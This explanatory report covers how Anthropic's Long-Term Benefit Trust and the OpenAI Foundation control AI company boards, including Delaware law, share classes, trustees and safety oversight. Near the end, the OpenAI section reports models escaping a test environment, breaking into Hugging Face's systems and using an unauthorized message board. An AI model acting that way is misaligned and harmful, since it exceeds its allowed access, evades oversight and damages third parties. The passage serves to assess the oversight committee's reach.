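# AI company boards that answer to an independent trust as well as to shareholders

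## What it means for a board to answer to someone

The board of an ordinary company answers to its shareholders, who elect the directors and can vote them out. A few AI companies have instead given a separate body with a public purpose the power to choose some or all of their directors. The main cases are Anthropic, whose Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of share that carries the right to elect directors, and OpenAI, whose business has operated since October 2025 as a company controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. An independent trust, in the strict sense, is a body that holds legal power over a company's board and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's trust fits this definition, but the OpenAI Foundation fits it only loosely because it owns a large stake in OpenAI's business. A board has dual accountability when shareholders can elect and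 remove some of its directors and an independent trust can elect and remove others.

Supporters think such a board will make better decisions when those decisions could hurt people outside the company. Critics expect confusion, or trustees too weak to matter. Who is right depends partly on what outsiders can legally do to a board, which is mostly a question of Delaware law because both companies are Delaware corporations.

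### Boards, votes and share classes

Section 141 of Delaware's corporation statute (*Directors and Officers*) puts a corporation's business and affairs under the direction of its board. The board chooses the chief executive, approves the largest transactions and leaves daily management to the people it has hired. Directors act as a group, so a lone director can question and dissent but cannot order anything. By default, a majority of directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. A company can replace most such rules in its certificate of incorporation, usually called its charter.

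The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* sets the default rules for elections. Stockholders (Delaware's term for shareholders) elect directors every year, with one vote per share, and the candidates with the most votes win even without a majority. If a company goes thirteen months without an election, any stockholder or director can ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to order a meeting. Between elections, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove a director without giving a reason.

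An investor can dominate these votes with much less than half the shares. The judge in the Delaware opinion *Guilbeau v. Footprint* (2026) considered an investor with 26.4% of the votes at a meeting where 80% of the votes turn out. That investor wins a simple majority vote if about 27% of the other shares present go the same way, while opponents need 76% of those shares to win.

Share classes can split the power to elect directors even more sharply. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends*, a corporation may issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. Under Section 141, a charter may give one class the right to elect one or more directors, and may give those directors more than one vote each. The class need not carry a substantial claim on profits. A trustee who holds shares for someone else's benefit, or for a purpose, is entitled to vote them.

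On a board of five, the ordinary shareholders might elect two directors while a trust holding a single share elects three. The ordinary shareholders would be entitled to nearly all the profits but could not choose the majority of the board. They also could not remove that majority without cause, because when a class of stock elects its own directors, only that class can remove them without cause. Anthropic's Class T share, which its trust holds, relies on these rules for electing and removing directors.

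### Suing, removing and being told

A board can "answer to" someone in three ways. Directors are legally accountable to those who can sue them for failing in their duties, electorally accountable to those who can remove them, and informationally accountable to those they must tell what they are doing. In an ordinary corporation, stockholders hold the main rights of all three kinds, so it is easy to forget that they are separate. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it pointed out that the rights to elect, remove and sue directors belong exclusively to stockholders, and that companies often also pay directors in shares, which aligns their incentives with those of stockholders.

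Information gets the least attention of the three, but the others depend on it, because nobody can sensibly remove a director over a decision they never heard about. Directors who lose their seats can also lose their access to information. Chancery Pulse (2026), a digest of Delaware decisions, describes a May 2026 case in which a former director of a company called Tribal Ready sued to inspect its records. The court dismissed the suit because stockholders had voted him off the board before he filed it. Stockholders also have inspection rights. According to Potter Anderson's *2025 Year in Review*, Delaware amended the rules on stockholders' inspection demands in 2025, and the state's Supreme Court upheld the change in February 2026.

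An independent trust can hold one kind of power without the others. For example, it may be able to replace most of a board but have no automatic right to see a safety report.

### Whom a specially elected director serves

Under Delaware law, every director owes fiduciary duties, meaning duties of care and loyalty, to the corporation and its stockholders as a whole, regardless of who put them on the board. The Court of Chancery held as early as 1987, in a case that Laster and Zeberkiwicz (2014) cite, that directors elected by a special class owe that class no special duty.

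The best-known application concerned money, not public purposes. Trados, a software company, had sold preferred stock to venture capital funds. Holders of preferred stock collect a set amount from a sale of the company before holders of common (ordinary) stock collect anything. In 2005 the board, which included people from the funds, sold Trados for $60 million. Managers and other employees received $7.8 million under a bonus plan. The preferred holders had a claim to $57.9 million and received the remaining $52.2 million or so. The common stockholders got nothing, and one of them sued.

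In the Delaware case *In re Trados* (2013), Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that directors must try to maximise the corporation's value for its residual claimants, the people who own whatever remains after the company has honoured its contracts. The special rights of preferred stock count as contract rights for this purpose. Some scholars had argued that directors' duties should depend on who controlled the board, so a board elected by preferred stockholders could favour them at the common stockholders' expense. Laster rejected this rule, which would have been an obvious model for a board that owed its first loyalty to a trust.

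Three of the Trados directors were also fiduciaries of the venture funds, so they owed undivided loyalty to two groups whose interests had diverged. Six of the seven directors, including the managers who profited from the sale, lacked independence, so Laster required the defendants to prove both fair dealing and a fair price. They succeeded, and Berger (2013) reported in *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds Trados Transaction as Entirely Fair* that the court found no breach of duty by the directors.

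For a company with a trust, the position of those three directors matters as much as the general rule. A director whom the trust elects, but who has no other tie to it, owes it no extra duty. A trustee who also took a board seat would be more like the venture capitalists, with legal duties to both the trust and the company. Those dual duties become a ground for challenge only when the interests of the trust and the company diverge.

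The rule has not softened since. Laster restated it in April 2026 in *Guilbeau*, quoted in Jenkins (2026), *Fiduciary Duties*: "Delaware law does not generally recognize constituency directors." A director breaches the duty of loyalty by acting for the investors who appointed them at the expense of the corporation and its stockholders as a whole. Directors sometimes oppose the investors who nominated them. Delaware Business Court Insider (2011) gives the example of Air Products, which won seats for three nominees on the board of Airgas, a rival it was trying to take over. The three then joined the other directors in rejecting Air Products' offer as too low.

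Directors may not usually behave this way. *The Constituency Director* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008) quotes the practical objection that separate elections for separate classes have little point if the winners do not speak for the people who chose them. Gelter and Helleringer think the tension between partisan selection and uniform duty comes close to hypocrisy. Both observations are probably right about how boards work, and they help explain why anyone would give a trust a vote. The trust cannot lawfully dictate how its directors decide, because directors must use their own judgement, but it can pick people who already care about its purpose and replace them if their decisions disappoint. These are its main tools, along with any influence it gains from the prospect of removal.

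### What changes in a public benefit corporation

According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026), directors of a conventional corporation may consider employees, customers or the public only to the extent that this advances the stockholders' financial interests. A trust-elected director of such a company who gave up profit purely for the public's sake would breach their duty, even if the trust approved.

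Delaware has offered an alternative since 2013. Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit corporation as a for-profit company intended to produce one or more public benefits, which its charter must name. Section 365 then requires the board to balance

- the stockholders' financial interests,
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and
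- the public benefit named in the charter.

The first court ruling on how this affects directors' duties came on July 29, 2026, when the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a private public benefit corporation, had raised money from two existing investors on terms that could lift their combined holding from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, and the court dismissed their claims. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such obligation and must balance all three interests even when selling control (Wachtell Lipton, 2026).

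*Drakes Landing* did not settle how the *Trados* rule applies to public benefit corporations. One investor had two designees on MPower's board, but the stockholders' claims of breach were against the independent committee that negotiated the deal. The statute still suggests an answer. Under section 361, general corporation law applies to these companies except where the special provisions differ, and none of those provisions creates a duty to the class that elects a director. Section 365 also rules out a duty to anyone based solely on their interest in the public benefit. Directors therefore apparently owe their duty to the same people as in an ordinary corporation, although its content changes. A trust-elected director must weigh profit, affected people and public benefit, as a shareholder-elected director must, and neither the trust nor the public gains a personal claim on that director's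 loyalty.

The statute also largely protects directors who get the balance wrong. A balancing decision satisfies their fiduciary duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) explains that the court read the last condition as excluding only corporate waste, roughly a decision so one-sided that it throws away the company's assets. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by a director without a conflict of interest does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on directors' liability and indemnification. A board can strongly favour either profit or public benefit and stay within these limits.

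Few people can test the matter in court anyway. Section 367 restricts suits over the balancing duty to stockholders who together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. Plaintiffs would need to hold $2 billion of shares in a private company worth $100 billion, but only $2 million if the same company were listed. Members of the public cannot sue. On the plain wording, a trust that holds only a handful of shares could not sue either, even if it elects most of the board.

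The duty to inform is narrow as well. At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement of its public-benefit objectives, how it measures them and how well it has done. It does not have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

### Trusts with a purpose and no beneficiary

A trust ordinarily has beneficiaries, named or identifiable people for whom the trustees manage property and who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. Anthropic's trust is instead a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a stated purpose. The traditional common law treated a noncharitable trust without beneficiaries as invalid, but section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code lets a trust pursue any declared purpose, charitable or not, that is not impossible to achieve. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) lists uses that include keeping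 a car collection together, maintaining a cryogenically preserved person and, increasingly, looking after a business.

When a trust has no beneficiary to complain, someone else has to hold the trustees to its purpose. For charities, the state attorney general does much of this work. Chancery Pulse (2026) notes that the office monitors charitable entities and will object to irregular paperwork. OpenAI's foundation is a charity, so it comes under this kind of supervision. Section 3556 does not provide a public official to oversee a noncharitable purpose trust. Such a trust relies on an "enforcer", whom its terms can name.

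The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, in force since August 21, 2025, spelled out the enforcer's role for new and existing trusts. If no enforcer is willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint one. By default, someone with an interest in the trust's purpose can ask the court to appoint or remove an enforcer, but a "general public interest" does not qualify. The trust's terms may give one person the exclusive right to enforce it.

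Whoever drafts the trust has great influence over who can enforce it. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the design of its trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trust agreement lets the company and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders enforce the trust. A citizen who thought the trustees were neglecting humanity's long-term benefit would have no standing merely as a member of the public.

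### Why Anthropic wanted more than the ordinary form

Anthropic gives an economic reason for this structure. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that reflect how its conduct harms them, but the general public has no contract with the company and so no such chance. Economists call costs and benefits that fall on outsiders externalities, and Anthropic's examples of harmful ones include factory pollution and the systemic risk that banks create. It argued that AI might produce externalities on an unprecedented scale, from national security risks to "fundamental threats to humanity", and that the larger they are, the less one should expect a board under stockholder pressure to protect outsiders.

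Ordinary Delaware law partly supports this. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta stockholder argued in the Delaware Court of Chancery that directors should serve investors who hold the whole market and so lose when one company damages the wider economy. The court dismissed the suit. As Kramer Levin's *Court Dismisses Stockholder Suit Against Meta* explains, directors may consider effects on society while pursuing their own company's long-term value, and a charter can tailor their duties further. By default, then, directors may consider harm to outsiders when it is likely to hurt the company too.

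The public benefit form allows directors to weigh the public interest, but only stockholders can remove them for failing to do so. Anthropic thought this permission was not enough, and meant the trust to supply the missing incentive at rare, high-stakes moments. It did not expect the trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. Anthropic gave the example of ensuring that leaders have reason to evaluate new models carefully for catastrophic risks when being first to market would be more profitable.

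Governments usually deal with externalities through regulation. Morley and colleagues wrote that the founders were motivated partly by its absence, because in 2023 AI companies did not yet face the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies. By that reasoning, the case for a trust is strongest where outside rules are weakest, and it depends on trustees being willing to use their votes.

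## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and its powers

The main power of Anthropic's trust is to elect and remove directors. Anthropic (2026) announced the closing of its initial public offering (IPO) on November 20, 2026. Since then, the trust has been able to elect four of the seven directors, while the co-founders choose the other three through a special share they own. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, the board was smaller, the co-founders had no such share, and the rules for overruling the trustees were different.

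### The 2023 design

Anthropic had a five-seat board in 2023. The company created a new class of stock, Class T, and gave it to the trustees. Morley and colleagues wrote that Class T would elect one director at first, then two, and eventually three, as time passed or as the company reached certain milestones. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that the milestones depended on time and on how much money the company had raised, and that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years regardless. Investors in the Series C and later funding rounds got a board seat of their own.

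In the early stages, the trust's one or two directors could win a vote only with support from directors elected by others. The third seat would let the trust's directors win a vote on their own if they all agreed.

### The charter before the public offering

By October 2026, Anthropic's board had grown to seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, describes who elected each director under the charter in force on October 7, 2026.

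| Who elected the seat | Director | On the board |
|---|---|---|
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei, chief executive | Co-founder |
| Common shareholders | Daniela Amodei, president | Co-founder |
| Voting preferred shareholders | Yasmin Razavi, of the venture firm Spark Capital | Since 2023 |
| The trust | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | Since May 2025 |
| The trust | Chris Liddell, former chief financial officer of Microsoft | Since February 2026 |
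| The trust | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | Since April 2026 |
| The trust | Vacant; previously Jay Kreps, chief executive of Confluent | Kreps served from May 2024 to May 2026 |

Anthropic did not say who appointed Liddell, so loops inferred by elimination that the trust did. loops was also guessing about why Kreps left, but thought a conflict of interest was likely.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus, reports that the trust has held the right to elect four directors, a majority of the board, since February 2026. The original plan set a deadline of 2027. The trust did not have a fourth sitting director until Narasimhan's appointment on April 14, and Kreps left in May, so trust-elected directors made up most of the board for a matter of weeks in the period up to October 7.

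Razavi's seat once carried more power. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions, listed in a separate unpublished agreement, needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred shareholders. By October 2026, that director's only special role under the charter itself was to approve some issues of new stock, such as new employee option plans. If the director refused, the board could still issue the stock, but provisions protecting existing investors against dilution would apply. loops thought the Investors' Rights Agreement, also unpublished, probably gave the director further powers.

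### A three-to-three vote

The empty seat mattered because of how the charter handled ties. Suppose the six sitting directors had met in October 2026 to decide whether to release a new model, and Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan had wanted to wait for more safety testing while Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi had wanted to go ahead.

Under Delaware's default rule, a motion to release the model would fail on a three-to-three vote, so the trust's directors could have blocked it, though they could not have passed a motion of their own. The pre-offering charter, however, gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie, provided that he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei was a director, so unless he had a conflict, the board would have approved the release. If a fourth trust-elected director had also wanted to wait, the vote would have been four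 to three against release, with no tie to break.

One vacancy could therefore make the trust-appointed directors lose votes that their majority would otherwise win. The trustees could fill the seat, and loops urged them to do so.

It is unclear whether the chief executive still has a deciding vote after the IPO. The cover page of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of the offering document that the company filed on November 17, does not mention tied votes. It describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which means a majority of all seats, including vacant ones. A vacancy can therefore still produce a tie. If the old rule was removed and not replaced, a tied motion now fails.

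### Five classes of stock

In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its co-founders extra votes, which its leaders had never had before, to help insulate them from outside shareholders. The following month, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve the change. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, set out five classes of common stock.

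| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | Yes | One vote per share on general matters, but never more than 49.9% of the total while Class F exists |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters only |
| F | One share, held by a company of seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not elect |
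| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote; generally converts to Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | One share, held by the trust | None | Electing and removing a majority of the board; no vote on general matters |

Class T consisted of 1,000 shares until September 17, 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one. This did not affect the trust's power, because the right to elect directors belongs to the class regardless of how many shares it contains.

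Class N keeps some very large owners out of the general vote. Zinner reports that after the offering Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%, not counting extra shares that the underwriters could buy. Both stakes are in Class N, as are the shares that seven technology companies, including Google, bought in a $26 billion private sale alongside the IPO. Some of these companies also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts give them rights that their shares do not, for example over when Anthropic can draw on financing. Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

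### The founders' share

A limited liability company, which the filings call the Founder LLC, holds the Class F share. Its members are Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown. Wise (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO Live* that Benjamin Mann is not a member. He has no part in the 50.1%, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is, in the prospectus's words, "often referred to as a co-founder".

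The LLC decides by a majority of its members, so any four of the seven can cast the whole 50.1%. The charter fixes the founders' votes as a percentage of the total, so issuing more Class A stock cannot dilute them. The founders also keep these votes if they sell or give away their own stock. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) puts each co-founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares and reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. These figures imply that the seven together own roughly a tenth of it. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they all did so, they would own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the general vote.

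If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A votes 60% for a proposal and 40% against, the Class F share adds about 30 percentage points for and 20 against, and the proposal passes with 60% overall. A deadlock among the founders therefore lets the Class A holders decide a general vote, whose outcome they otherwise cannot change. On a yes-or-no question, seven founders can deadlock only if at least one abstains. Deadlock would become easier if one founder left, since six can split evenly.

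Class F lapses once the number of founders in the LLC, originally seven, has stayed below three for 90 days. If only three members were left, two of them could direct the majority of the general vote. Class T has no expiry date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the filing, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic while Class F lasts and that the trust will run it once enough of them have left.

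### Which seats the trust and the founders fill

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, and the founders can fill those seats whenever most of them agree. The trust elects the other four through Class T. Popular AI (2026) observes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trust and the Founder LLC can together elect every director. Their powers can't be added up like shares of a single vote, however, because neither can vote on the seats the other fills.

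Before the IPO, outside investors who held voting preferred stock elected their own director. Now shareholders vote together to fill all three seats that the trust does not control, and the founders hold most of the votes. In practice, these three directors therefore answer to the founders, two of whom are the chief executive and the chair of the board. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that they will generally be unable to affect a director's election "regardless of how they vote".

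Anthropic is also a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, meaning that one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq lets such companies go without some protections it otherwise requires, including a board made up mostly of independent directors. Anthropic's trust can still supply independent directors to the board.

Zinner reports that the trust needs additional approval to fill one of its four seats on the seven-member board. Without that approval, it can choose only three directors, which is a minority. Its majority therefore depends partly on whoever gives the approval, and how much this matters depends on who that is and on what grounds they may refuse.

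### The trustees and their successors

The trust has five positions. On October 26, 2026, four people held them and one position was empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, has been a trustee since 2023. He is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and a former managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine, who joined in June 2025, runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank.
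- Ben Bernanke, who joined in June 2026, is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, is a Harvard physicist and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

Shah is the only one of the first five trustees still serving. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures. Matheny left in December 2023, Christiano in April 2024, and Bahl and Robinson by October 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar and former judge who joined in January 2026, had also left by then. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic published a statement in which Shah said the trust needed leaders who understood AI's growing part in geopolitical competition.

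Existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, according to Zinner's account of the rules in the final prospectus. They must first notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee, which gives the company a chance to comment or object, but Zinner mentions no veto. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. If all four sitting trustees vote, an appointment needs three votes, so two trustees could keep the fifth position empty.

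Shareholders, employees and the public do not vote on who becomes a trustee. Anthropic says trustees should be financially disinterested and have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. Trustees serve one-year terms, and when a term ends, the other trustees decide whether that person stays.

### What the trust can do between elections

Popular AI reports that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies the trust and its trustees any authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. The trustees do not approve individual products or decide how Claude, Anthropic's AI model, answers a question. They may advise the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of advanced AI, but the published descriptions include no obligation to follow that advice.

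The charter of October 2026, as loops read it, required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model to someone else or the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Anthropic had to give notice rather than get permission, so trustees who disliked a plan would still have to work through their directors. Some press accounts go further than this reading supports. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions.

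Advance notice is still useful because a sale of the company or the handover of a powerful model could be impossible to undo. If trustees learned of it afterwards, they could only punish the directors responsible. Notice gives them time to influence the decision by threatening removal. However, the trust's right to notice seems to have covered exceptional transactions, and many decisions that affect safety are not transactions. For example, a company can release a model to customers without transferring the model to them.

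The trust's one real veto under that charter was over converting Class T stock into ordinary common stock, so the shareholders could not use the conversion clause to take away its seats.

The trust may also be limited in how it uses its votes. loops inferred from references in the charter that the trust had signed a Voting Agreement, which was not public on October 7, 2026. Such agreements commonly commit shareholders to elect particular people or a particular party's nominees. This one may have bound the trust in choosing directors, but the charter's references to it do not show whether it did.

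### Who can override the trust

Because the trust was an experiment, Anthropic's 2023 design allowed sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders to change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic expected most changes to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It said the required supermajorities would grow as the trust gained power, reasoning that there would by then be more experience to draw on and more at stake. The figures in its earlier charters were 75% and 85%, and the higher one presumably applied to the later stage.

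This override is separate from the right of the company and some stockholders to enforce the trust by holding trustees to its terms. An override changes those terms, even if the trustees have followed them. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* drew attention to the override, arguing that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details.

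The override was harder to find by October 2026, when loops saw no provision in the charter that let other shareholders overrule the trust. Converting Class T shares required the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. But while the charter gives Class T its votes, a separate trust agreement governs the trustees who cast them. Loops concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the trust must be in that agreement, and supposed that the agreement let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Shareholders with that power would not need to change the charter's protection for Class T.

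The trust agreement was not public at that point, and the trust had no duty to file it. Loops called on Anthropic to publish it and the Voting Agreement, and suggested the IPO might make them public. On October 22, four days before Anthropic filed its S-1, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed.

The new structure appears to change who can override the trust. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders and employees together to do so, with the employees' votes coming from Class E. In September, before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a plan for employee stock that would carry tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Popular AI describes Class E as voting on "specified protections". Both descriptions are compatible with Mowshowitz's reading but don't confirm it.

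The cover pages of the October and November filings show that Class E shares go to employees other than the co-founders, carry no economic rights, and vote only on "certain limited matters". Overruling the trust could be one of those matters, but the cover pages do not list them or give a threshold. Mowshowitz's summary has no percentage either. His reading is plausible, and he went through the filing closely, but these sources do not give the exact conditions for an override.

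The old percentages are no guide to the new rule. On Mowshowitz's reading, employees have the deciding say in whether the trust survives, which raises a question about independence because they work for a company run by some of the founders. If a 75% threshold applied to today's general vote instead, the founders, with 50.1%, would also need about half of the Class A votes. At 85% they would need about 70% of the Class A votes. Public investors would then have a large say in the trust's survival.

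Anthropic also changed when it would authorize Class E. In the October filing, it planned to do so upon completion of the IPO, but by November 17 it planned to do so immediately before completion. If Class E is part of an override, the new timing would put the class in the charter before the new public shareholders arrived.

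## How the OpenAI Foundation controls its company's board

Unlike Anthropic's trust, the OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of its company, has chosen most of them from its own board, and owned about a quarter of the company when the current structure began.

### A special class of stock

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. In 2024 it planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI changed the plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the structure announced on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit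 became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation with the same mission.

The Foundation controls the company through Class N stock. (Anthropic also has a Class N, but that one carries almost no votes.) Under the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation holds this stock. Only that board can decide to give the stock up. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to

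- change its stated mission or its corporate governance guidelines,
- sell itself or its material assets,
- issue more Class N stock,
- create other stock that votes on directors, with some exceptions for a class called Class B, or
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N.

The memorandum also gives the Foundation the power to remove directors, but does not describe this power as exclusive. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, reports in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the company's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. It adds that shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

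Investors would find it difficult to remove a director if the Foundation objected. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If each share had one vote, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of their combined votes to reach the required two-thirds, which would have been impossible without Microsoft. They would also have had no say over the replacement, because the Foundation fills every vacancy.

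### A controller with money at stake

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at closing. OpenAI's *Our structure* also describes a warrant, a right to receive more shares later, which pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The Foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025 valued its equity at $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares at $26.8 billion, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

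OpenAI presents the stake as a way to give the Foundation more resources as the company grows. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed when the public would benefit from caution. The Foundation's directors would not profit personally from the stake, because the proceeds would go to the charity, whose priorities include disease research and reducing harm from AI. But they could face a conflict, since delaying a lucrative model might leave the Foundation with less to give away. Anthropic's trustees do not face this conflict because their trust's share has no claim on profits.

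### What the attorneys general required on safety

OpenAI agreed to a stricter rule for "safety and security issues" than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance interests. On these issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

Suppose a month of extra testing would cost either company $1 billion in sales. An Anthropic director could weigh that loss against the risk to the public. An OpenAI director could not count it as a loss to stockholders, but could perhaps argue that the money would have advanced the mission by paying for safety research. OpenAI's rule therefore limits the reasons its directors may give, but does not guarantee a cautious decision.

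The rule's effect also depends on which decisions it covers. OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security" when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed its compliance with the agreements in September 2026. The campaign had earlier regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover lobbying, where profit and mission could also conflict.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over these decisions. It oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model's risks fall within the company's own limits. The California memorandum also required a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. Neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority was public when Not For Private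 Gain wrote its review.

The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board. He may attend all meetings of the board and its committees, and he must receive the information directors regularly receive, plus anything else they receive about safety and security. His access is much broader than that of Anthropic's trust, which appears to have a right to advance notice only of certain transactions.

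The committee has used its powers. In May 2026, Kolter testified in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony is good evidence that the committee can slow a release, but it does not show how serious the risks were or how much the delays cost.

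In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had seen earlier signs of trouble, including agents using an unauthorized message board from May, but Not For Private Gain found no public record of whether anyone had told the committee. The committee's power to halt a release would not have stopped the attack because the models were still in testing. Its authority over development could have applied, but only if it had heard about the problems in time.

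Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff. Its members are part-time directors who must oversee a company that runs thousands of technical tests. OpenAI is supposed to give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs for free, and the Foundation's board has the final say on what is reasonable. If the committee is short of staff, that could therefore be the Foundation's choice as well as the company's.

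### Notice and enforcement

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material reduction in its own Class N rights, or a move of either organization's headquarters out of California. Delaware's attorney general must receive advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

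Notice gives officials time to examine a change and go to court before it happens, but not the power to veto it. If California hires outside experts to review a transaction, the Foundation must pay reasonable costs. A San Francisco court hears disputes over the California memorandum, and the attorney general and the Foundation must both agree in writing to end the memorandum.

The attorneys general can also act under ordinary charity law. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Not For Private Gain concluded that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission, or let the company release a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

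Officials need information to do this. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the California office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. When Not For Private Gain wrote its September review, the company had not published its first report, which was not yet due.

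### Two boards with mostly the same members

In October 2025, the Foundation had eight directors, and all of them except Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said it chose this arrangement "to avoid fragmented governance" and so that the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success would "advance together".

This reasoning is somewhat persuasive. Foundation directors who sit on the company's board learn about its plans at the same time as the other directors, without having to depend on reports from managers. Separate boards might also give managers conflicting instructions.

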